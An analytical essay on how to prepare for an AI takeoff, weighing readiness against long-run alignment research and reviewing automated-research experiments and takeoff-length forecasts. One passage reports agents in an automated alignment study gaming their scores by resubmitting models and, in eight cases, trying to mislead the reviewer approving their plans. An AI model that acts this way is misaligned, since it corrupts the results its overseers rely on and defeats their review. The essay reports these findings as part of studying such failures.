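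Both tables hold the amount of AI labour constant, which probably understates the effect of delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, if current trends continued until AI matched human research effort, AI's effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, a safety team that always used AI a month behind the best available would lose about a quarter of its potential AI labour, and a team three months behind would lose more than half.

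### What automated researchers could do in 2026

How much of this labour would be useful depends on the task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten known faults in language models, such as deceiving users, flattering them and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its scores on several tests and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

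For all ten faults, the best method improved on the untrained model in a further test the agents had never worked on. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

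Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Short human proposals for training methods therefore already look replaceable.

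One trial resembled Cotra's plan more closely, because a weaker system worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit doesn't show how the model behaves in other respects.

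Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but a hostile system would try harder to escape detection than these agents did.

Agents did much worse when they had no score to measure their success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, additional credit for processors and full web access. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

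The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these failures.

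The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions themselves, knew that AI had written the work. The result may not hold for long, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5. The result still shows why counting AI labour in human equivalents can mislead. If AI labour were a tenth as useful on open-ended questions as on measurable ones, the 10,000 researcher-years would count as only 1,000 on the open-ended ones. The 2,000 researcher-years of earlier human work would then make up two-thirds of the total instead of a sixth.

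OpenAI's own measurements, which it called preliminary, show a similar division of labour. On 6 September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

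### Which preparations AI systems could not make for themselves

These results suggest that building tests is the complementary work to do first. The agents of Chen and colleagues succeeded because people had already built tests for the ten faults. When the agents could practise on only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. If a fault is new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have written a test, the agents would have no way to measure their progress. Some faults may also appear only after a system has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would be slow. Safety research could then fall behind capability research even if both had the same AI labour.

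Carlsmith expected this to hold more widely. He was fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments can check, and less so about conceptual research, which people can often check only by thinking about it. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to judge new work. Collecting examples and expert judgements now would therefore make later AI labour more useful. He also thought automated experiments could improve the methods for judging conceptual work, so this shortage might shrink during the window.

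AI systems may supply some complements themselves. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, other agents surveyed the published research before the main work began. In one trial, agents trying to reduce flattery achieved 29.4 per cent of the possible improvement with the survey and 20.7 per cent without it. People had written the research, but they didn't have to organise it. The paper also proposes software that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a test. Cotra expected that AI systems good at AI research could help train others for tasks they did badly, such as biodefence. If AI could soon produce certain data or software for itself, preparing them in advance would be replaceable work.

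Preparations that take calendar time or need someone's authority should keep their value longer. Cotra expected AI to be better at writing a plan than at running thousands of people and robots for a year to carry it out, because AI learns more easily from quick feedback. She suggested that people specialise now in what AI would find hardest. Physical stockpiles are one example. Public ideas are another, according to 80,000 Hours, since a proposal such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI may need years to become familiar. Government officials also need permission to use AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that British and American officials who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best public models, and recommends changing the rules and training staff in advance.

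People outside the leading companies also need access to AI labour. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, or charge more than a charity could pay because the company could use the same processors to train a stronger model. Cotra suggested that a funder could buy processors, or shares in companies such as Nvidia that would rise in value if computing power became scarce. A funder that owned processors would also need the right to run the newest models on them. Cotra thought access would probably be open at the start of takeoff, because the leading companies were so closely matched, but was unsure how long this would last.

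A commitment to use a set share of AI labour for safety could matter more than any of these. In the example with 100,000 human equivalents, each percentage point moved to safety adds 1,000 researcher-years in a one-year window, half as much as all the work done before takeoff. Only people with authority over a company can make such a commitment, and they will find it hardest to make once takeoff has begun and their rivals are close behind.

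## Does a peak in the middle favour readiness over long-run research?

Readiness includes thresholds, stockpiles, trained inspectors and a company's commitment to spend part of its AI labour on safety. If preparation has the most leverage in an intermediate takeoff, and readiness is what people use then, it may seem that anyone preparing for takeoff should put readiness ahead of long-run research.

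### From a peak to a priority

The peak comes from comparing one preparation across takeoffs of different lengths, but setting priorities means comparing different preparations in the same takeoff. In the simple model, a plan that takes six months on average to come into use has a leverage of 0.62 in a year-long takeoff, which is about its highest. A finished safety method that works from the first day has a leverage of 0.72 in the same takeoff, although its leverage would be even higher in a shorter one. So the method has more leverage than the plan even at the takeoff length that suits the plan best.

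Another problem with the inference is that long-run research, though slow to complete, can be used during takeoff if it is finished in time. If researchers complete a theory of alignment in 2036, developers can use it from the first day if takeoff begins in 2040, but not if it begins in 2030. Whether the research is ready therefore depends on when takeoff begins, which nobody can work out from how long takeoff lasts.

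Some invented numbers show how much the timeline matters. Suppose a piece of readiness takes a year to build and then loses half its value every three years, as staff leave and AI systems change. Suppose a research programme takes ten years, has one chance in five of succeeding, and loses half its value every twenty years. As before, people need six months on average to bring the readiness into use, while successful research works at once. Multiplying these factors by the need for each gives the leverage of work that begins today:

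| | Takeoff lasts two weeks | Takeoff lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff begins in 2 years** | Readiness 0.06, research 0 | Readiness 0.49, research 0 |
| **Takeoff begins in 20 years** | Readiness 0.001, research 0.14 | Readiness 0.008, research 0.10 |

Readiness does better if takeoff begins in two years and research does better if it begins in twenty, however long takeoff lasts. The length of takeoff changes only the size of the difference. Readiness scores badly in the later takeoffs because it has gone out of date by then, but people could build it afresh in year 18, when it would be too late to start and finish a ten-year research programme.

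The peak matters once the timeline is uncertain. For a one-year takeoff, readiness is the better choice if the chance of the early start is above about 16 per cent. For a two-week takeoff, that threshold rises to about 70 per cent. The thresholds differ only because people need six months to put the readiness into use. For an automatic rule, which needs no such time, the threshold is about 14 per cent at either length.

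How early takeoff starts may also be related to how long it lasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, because a new system would have less spare computing power to use. If he is right, intermediate takeoffs are more likely to start early, which strengthens the case for readiness. This is a conjecture, though, and it depends on whether a single new idea could suddenly make existing computers far more useful.

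### When to do which work

In July 2014, six weeks before Ord and Cotton-Barratt published their essay on takeoff speeds, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examined how the value of such work depends on when people do it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent disaster for humanity.

He began with what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of the problem was more critical, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. If she had waited, she could have chosen better. So, other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is worth more the later it is done.

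Ord named three kinds of work that can be worth more when done early. Course setting means finding out which direction an effort should take and turning it that way, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities that need little upkeep, such as by taking a degree at the start of a career. Growth means work that produces more work later. Ord thought an early hour spent persuading others to join a cause could well yield a hundred hours of their work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

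He added that deep research may have to happen in sequence, like building a skyscraper. He was least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. If both estimates are right, an hour of growth or course setting would be worth a hundred hours of specific research. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real, earns academic respect for the subject, or gives supporters something concrete to fund.

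These categories cut across the distinction between readiness and long-run research. Trained staff, money and the trust of officials are flexible resources that can be redirected when the danger becomes clearer, so Ord's argument favours building them up early. An emergency plan written for today's models is specific work and suffers from nearsightedness as much as an alignment theory does. The theory also needs sequential work, which is a reason to start it early that the plan lacks.

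Ord's advice also assumed 25 to 35 years of preparation, based on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year turns one hour of work into a hundred in about 25 years, but into only 1.7 in three years. People who expect takeoff within a few years therefore have little reason to follow his advice on growth, though course setting can be useful within months.

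A year later, Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this, but uncertainty about when AI will arrive led him to give early risks more weight. He compared AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with AI that comes "later", in the 50 years after that. If *p* is the probability of a scenario, *n* the relevance of today's work to it, and *r* all the resources that people will have spent on it by the time they need a solution, then

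value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*_soon / *p*_later) × (*n*_soon / *n*_later) × (*r*_later / *r*_soon)

The last ratio is inverted because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median ratios were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources, which multiply to about 3.3. On these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though his colleagues thought the early scenario much less likely.

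His second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase now remains a 1 per cent increase until people need the solution. The date of the deadline then doesn't affect the comparison, but the amount of work people have already done on each problem does. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on the later problem was therefore worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the earlier one.

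Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and he warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. The five estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, which moves the first model's result from 0.5 to 10. His relevance and resource figures date from 2015. If they still held, the early scenario would deserve priority if its probability were above about 6 per cent on the first model, or above 25 per cent on the second.

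Cotton-Barratt recommended different work depending on when AI arrives. If it arrives early, researchers should look for solutions directly and may need to assume a particular kind of system, so that they have at least some cases solved. If it arrives later, they can try for something more comprehensive and put more effort into bringing in new people. This is close to the choice between readiness and long-run research, but he based it on the timeline and did not mention how long takeoff lasts. He preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a single strategy meant to suit both scenarios. The Center on Long-Term Risk later modelled AI safety spending and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now, which supports his emphasis on acting early, at least for money.

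A 2023 debate about whether safety researchers should avoid speeding up AI included an argument for discounting early work more steeply. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticised the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, for playing down the harm of doing so. A reply, evidently by Christiano, argued that time close to takeoff is worth much more than time now, because investment in safety rises as the danger becomes immediate and research improves when people have the dangerous systems in front of them. It estimated that most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. In its example, if faster progress today loses a year now but gains half a year later, and later years are worth twice as much, the two effects cancel out.

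Someone discussing Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* later quoted the reply, crediting it to "Paul", as the best defence of Altman's preference for short timelines and slow takeoffs. The discount favours having skilled people, money and access to AI systems available when takeoff begins. It doesn't favour readiness in general, because it applies to detailed emergency plans as well as long-run research. It also applies to most early work but not all, since the average gap was smaller than tenfold, according to the reply. Some early work must therefore be worth far more than the rest, and people need a way to recognise it.

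### What should not wait for later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse responded to a sceptic who says that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve the other problems. They agreed that some work can wait. Nanotechnology, for instance, will probably come late in takeoff, so they saw limited value in preparing for it now beyond having a few people develop expertise. But they thought people should not leave work to later AI if it meets any of three conditions.

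A challenge may arrive before AI that could deal with it. For example, a group might seize a country, or an AI company, with the help of moderately capable AI. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to undo the coup, because the group would control it. Early work can also delay a challenge until AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested an agreement not to send space probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people could use superintelligence to think about how to govern space settlement before it begins.

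Another is that the opportunity closes early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in office when takeoff begins may still be there when it ends. Work to put responsible people in those jobs therefore has to happen before takeoff.

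The remaining condition is that early work makes AI's help available sooner, or gets people to use it. Leaders who have never worked with AI advisers may distrust them in a crisis, or accept only the advice they like. Building trust can take longer than an intermediate takeoff allows.

Most of the examples are readiness work, but alignment research also meets the condition about early challenges, because a dangerous AI could arrive before an aligned superintelligence that might have dealt with it. People could still leave much alignment research to weaker systems during takeoff, if those systems are useful before any AI is dangerous.

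Cotra's simpler rule, from her 80,000 Hours interview, is to do now whatever later AI systems will be worst at. It covers social agreement as well as stockpiles. AI systems might work out which terms would suit both the United States and China, but she expected that people from both countries would still have to meet, decide and ratify. Deep theory is a less obvious case. If each insight depends on the one before, a hundred AI systems working in parallel may have to wait until one finds the next step. The rule could therefore support some long-run research as well as much readiness. But Cotra also thought it plausible that AI will be very good at mathematics, in which case funders should shift towards mathematical work that AI can do in quantity and leave theory for later.

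### Five cases

The table shows how these considerations combine for five kinds of preparation. Its times are rough judgements, except the two and a half years for interpretability.

| Preparation | Time to build | How fast it goes out of date | Takeoff lengths at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning thresholds | Weeks to months | Within a model generation or two | Days to about three years |
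| Stockpiled protective equipment | One to several years | Needs restocking every few years | Any, but least in takeoffs of a decade or more |
| Draft US–China agreement | Months to draft, years to agree | Details in a year or two, principles slowly | Months to a few years, or any length once in force |
| Interpretability tools | Months per tool, about two and a half years to reach routine use | When model design changes | Months to a few years |
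| Foundational alignment theory | Ten years or more, perhaps never | Slowly, if it fits the right kind of AI | Any, if researchers finish it |

Warning thresholds are quick to write, but the tests behind them need constant work because models soon get top scores on any set. Ord's category of self-improvement covered only gains that need little upkeep, which excludes thresholds. Early effort is better spent deciding who may order a pause and what happens if managers object. Those arrangements could last through many changes of test, and companies will probably find them harder to accept when a rival is a month behind. In a ten-year takeoff, incidents would probably push companies to tighten their rules without waiting for a law, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

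A stockpile takes far longer to build but stays useful for longer. Masks protect against a virus whichever kind of AI designed it, so progress in AI doesn't make them useless, although they eventually expire. Once a virus is spreading, hospitals need equipment within weeks, even if the takeoff has eight years to run. Cotra thought that robots might speed up manufacturing by then, which would make an early stockpile less necessary. But AI might become good at designing viruses first, and a funder who waits for the robots is betting that it won't. A stockpile is the easiest of the five to recommend without a view on the timeline or the length of takeoff, because it meets both Cotra's rule and the condition that the challenge arrives early.

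A draft agreement between the United States and China takes little effort to write, but its value depends on having it ready before anyone knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the two countries promising that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. If value rises with the square root of what a country controls, and controlling everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. The best time for such a deal could therefore pass before takeoff ends, or before it starts if one side pulls clearly ahead.

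An agreement can also change how long takeoff lasts. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo discusses his team's Plan A, including how the two governments might agree to slow AI down. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development. Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A draft that helped bring about such a deal would be most useful if takeoff would otherwise last about a year, since governments would have time to sign it and a great deal to gain. In a two-week takeoff, an unsigned draft would be useless.

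Interpretability tools let people examine the computations inside an AI model instead of relying on what it writes. A probe, for example, is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags dangerous conversations. Cotra had discussed probes with 80,000 Hours about two and a half years before the 2025 interview, in which her interviewer called them pretty standard practice. She saw interpretability as one way for people to become confident enough to rely on AI systems' work. Without that confidence, they must either check everything, which slows the work, or give the systems enough freedom to take over. If the tools are ready when the window opens, people can therefore use AI's help sooner.

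Much of the engineering can nevertheless wait. The LessWrong post *you should delay engineering heavy research* recommends postponing work that AI will soon do easily, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested already did all the engineering for their projects unaided. The post makes an exception for work that spreads ideas, such as a new research agenda, because other researchers need time to take it up. It also says that someone without standing in the field or a plan to reach the right people may not influence anyone before AI overtakes the work. For interpretability, this suggests working now on what the tools should detect and how to check their results, and leaving much of the scaling-up to AI systems. Tools built for current models might also need rebuilding for later ones.

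Foundational alignment theory takes longest and may never succeed. A mathematical result stays true, but it can turn out to describe the wrong kind of system, as might have happened with methods designed for game-playing agents. Cotra's point about sequential insights suggests that an unfinished theory would still have some value during takeoff, although the usual view, which the two-by-two table above assumes, is that it would have no value.

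Suppose a theory needs five insights in sequence, and each takes people two years to find but will take AI systems a month. If takeoff begins in four years, researchers who start now will have found two of the five, and AI will need three months to find the rest instead of five months to find them all. In a six-month takeoff, that head start leaves three months for applying the theory instead of one. In a two-week takeoff the theory remains unfinished either way, and in a ten-year takeoff two months hardly matter. The value of unfinished long-run research can thus also peak at intermediate takeoff lengths. But in this example four years of human research shorten AI's work by only two months, and even that depends on AI being able to continue from where people stopped. If AI needed a year for each insight, the head start would save two years, but takeoff would have to last at least three years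 for AI to finish the theory.

### The best case for each

The strongest argument for readiness is that only people working now can prepare for a takeoff that begins in two or three years. If it begins in twenty, others will have most of that time to do long-run research, with better knowledge and probably better tools. Readiness can also provide more time for research. In the example of the five insights, human researchers alone would need ten years, and a deal that stretched a one-year takeoff to a decade would give them that time after takeoff had begun. No plausible head start in research would add as much. A durable slowdown would therefore be more valuable than almost any particular research project, but that value has to be discounted by the chance of getting one, which may be small.

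The best reply in favour of long-run research is that readiness helps people carry out a plan, and the plan may not work. Geoffrey Irving, who heads a new non-profit called Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the leading companies all have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thought the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will (Reed, 2026). He expects a crucial "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence, and Resolution is backing research that others neglect. If he is right, a company with excellent thresholds might pause on the correct day and then have no trustworthy method to use during the pause. AI labour might not fill the gap, since the agents of 2026 were weakest at the open-ended judgement that such research needs.

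*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two ways in which AI might contribute. If AI's output adds to what people produce, the research people do now becomes marginal. If AI instead multiplies what skilled people can do, each increment of skill they build now could be worth ten times as much in takeoff. People who have worked on a problem themselves would be able to direct AI systems on it as a supervisor directs graduate students. On the multiplicative model, long-run research is worth something even if its results are obsolete, because it trains the people who will judge the AI's work. Much of that benefit is readiness, however, so someone who wants it should choose problems that teach judgement over problems expected to yield a theory in 2040.

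The case for long-run research also rests on uncertainty about the timeline. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, that nobody should feel sure, and that people should plan their work as a portfolio. Ten-year projects have to begin while the timeline is still uncertain, because waiting until a late takeoff looks certain would use up much of the time available.

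The earlier invented numbers can illustrate how a funder might divide its money. Suppose it thinks takeoff is equally likely to begin in two years or in twenty, and that each doubling of spending on either kind of work produces a gain proportional to that work's leverage. The funder should then divide its money in proportion to each kind's average leverage across the two dates. If takeoff will last a year, readiness averages 0.25 and research 0.05, so about a sixth of the money should go to long-run research. If takeoff will last two weeks, about 70 per cent should go to long-run research. An intermediate takeoff is therefore a reason to spend more on readiness, but research should still get some of the money, whereas funding only the higher-ranked option would leave it with none.

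## How likely each takeoff length is, and what is at stake in each

The funder in that example knew how long takeoff would last and was unsure only about when it would begin. In practice nobody knows the length either, so anyone who prepares has to weigh several lengths against one another. A given length deserves attention in proportion to

*p* × *L* × *V*

where *p* and *L* are its probability and leverage, as before, and *V* is the value of success, meaning how much better the future would be if people solved the problem than if they failed.

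### How probability changes the priorities

The simple model gave a leverage of 0.15 for a one-month takeoff, 0.62 for a one-year takeoff and 0.04 for a ten-year takeoff. If success is worth the same in all three, a one-month takeoff deserves as much attention as a one-year takeoff only if it is about four times as likely (0.62/0.15 ≈ 4.1), and a ten-year takeoff only if it is about seventeen times as likely. Differences in *V* change these thresholds. If a month-long takeoff tends to leave a few people in control of everything, avoiding disaster there might be worth only three-quarters as much, which would raise the threshold from 4.1 to 5.5.

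Suppose one forecaster expects a fast takeoff and gives the three lengths probabilities of 30, 55 and 15 per cent. Another expects a slow one and gives them 2, 18 and 80 per cent. The table shows how each should divide their attention, with *V* held constant. The flatter figures (0.57, 0.80 and 0.52) come from the version of the model where half of preparation needs no window and improvisation solves at most half of the problem.

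| Forecaster | Leverage figures | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects speed | Basic | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Expects speed | Flatter | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| Expects delay | Basic | 2% | 76% | 22% |
| Expects delay | Flatter | 2% | 25% | 73% |

Under either set of figures, a forecaster who expects a fast takeoff should prepare mainly for one that lasts a year, but a forecaster who expects a slow takeoff should do so only if society would solve nearly everything by itself in ten years. Forecasts of takeoff length therefore matter most to people who doubt that society would cope.

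### Forecasts of a software-driven takeoff

The most explicit forecasts concern a takeoff driven by software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better AI system for AI research almost as soon as it exists. Most of the improvement in a takeoff that lasts only a year or so therefore has to come from software.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled progress after AI had fully automated AI research, counting only gains from software. The results depend on how much automation speeds up software progress at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, how much effort is wasted when many AI researchers work in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave each quantity a range of values and ran the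 model many times. According to Forethought's newsletter, they estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

These figures are amounts of progress, so turning them into a takeoff length requires a guess about how much progress separates AI that automates research from AI far more capable than people. The chance that takeoff lasts less than a year is about 60 per cent if that gap is three years of progress at the ordinary pace, and about 20 per cent if it is ten years.

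On the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson and Houlden called the model "extremely basic" and said they did not put much faith in its specific numbers. Their estimate of the limits of software is especially uncertain, because they made it by asking people to guess. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one of them accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would give more probability to very dramatic accelerations.

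In September 2026, a larger group of researchers reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The group includes Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether full automation leads to one depends largely on MacAskill's question of whether doubling cognitive effort more than doubles output. They express the answer as *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates while *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1 and slows down below it.

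Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress would then take about five weeks.

### What the estimates imply for takeoff length

A simplified version of this model, which is not in the paper, shows how takeoff length depends on *r*. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *S* all the research done so far, with *A* = *S*^*r*. Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to *A*, because more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A*, written *g*, is then proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*), and so

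d*g*/d*t* = (1 − 1/*r*) · *g*²

Let *g*₀ be the growth rate at the moment of full automation. Solving the equation gives the time needed to make as much progress as *n* years at that starting pace:

*T* = (1 − e^(−*cn*)) / *c*, where *c* = (1 − 1/*r*) · *g*₀

The table uses a *g*₀ of 1.8, so software efficiency is growing about sixfold a year when automation arrives. With *r* at 1.5, this reproduces the tenfold increase in pace after a year and a half.

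| Returns to research (*r*) | Time to make 3 years' progress | Time to make 10 years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 years | about 200 years |
| 1.0 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

For every value of *r* in the historical range, takeoff lasts between one and about three years, which makes it intermediate. At the higher values, the total progress required hardly affects the length of takeoff, because most of the extra progress happens in the last few weeks. Takeoff would last ten years or more only if *r* were close to 1 or below it. That remains possible because the estimates rest on little data and *r* could fall as the easier improvements run out.

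Very short takeoffs need a sudden jump at the start. If full automation immediately made software progress five times as fast, every duration in the table would shrink to a fifth, and with *r* at 1.5 a distance of three years would take just over three months. Covering it in one month would require automation to immediately make progress about seventeen times as fast. That could happen if one missing skill were holding back a huge AI workforce. It is less likely if AI takes over research gradually, since much of the speed-up would then come before full automation.

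Training time and computing power are other reasons to doubt a one-month takeoff. Chan and colleagues note that the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. A company could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how far this can go. Experiments also use computing power, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot drive a takeoff if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers may find ways to learn from small experiments.

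A lack of data could hold back some abilities more than others. An AI can test a change to its own code and see the result at once, but progress in biology may depend on slow, costly real-world experiments. AI might therefore surpass people at AI research long before it surpasses them generally, so takeoff could begin years earlier under the modern definition than under Bostrom's.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

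These calculations assume full automation, which had not arrived in 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead examine how strongly AI already feeds back into AI research. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

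They measure each link in the feedback as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms directly, by using up the easier ideas or opening the way to new ones, and indirectly, by making AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself if the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1.

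Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.6, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent increase in AI capability produces 0.6 per cent more discoveries. The effect through AI is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total is 0.9. Each improvement helps produce the next, but progress still fades unless people add more researchers or chips. If a 1 per cent increase in AI capability instead produced 1 per cent more discoveries, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

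Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the factor of 4 that the condition requires. But they found that the gain had been rising, so they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

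This is compatible with the estimates of *r* above 1, which describe what would happen after full automation. But in September 2026, the best available calculation put the feedback below the level that would drive an intermediate takeoff. The calculation depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues stressed the vast uncertainty in both their data and their model.

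### The forecasts of November 2026

Evidence from inside a leading company, Anthropic, followed two months later. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing its data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

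Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain.

METR acknowledged that the 1.9 figure may overstate the change. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In informal polls, employees using the newest model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated these answers as very weak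 evidence. Employees gave the answers little thought, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, and the company was still adding computing power. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review.

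Forecasters nevertheless reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (four-fifths of a 0.9 increase is 0.72). Even their most aggressive previous forecast, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

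They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, AI will have passed both milestones less than fourteen months after the post. In a simple model by Davidson, which they cite, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can drive the acceleration.

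AI Futures Project's previous model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), implied a longer takeoff. It forecast both the full automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence. A Japanese commentary on it, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the central dates as May 2031 and July 2034, a little over three years apart. Within a year, the group moved its forecast for the start of takeoff about four years earlier and appears to have shortened the takeoff too. Both lengths are close to the intermediate range, but the dates would call for very different preparation.

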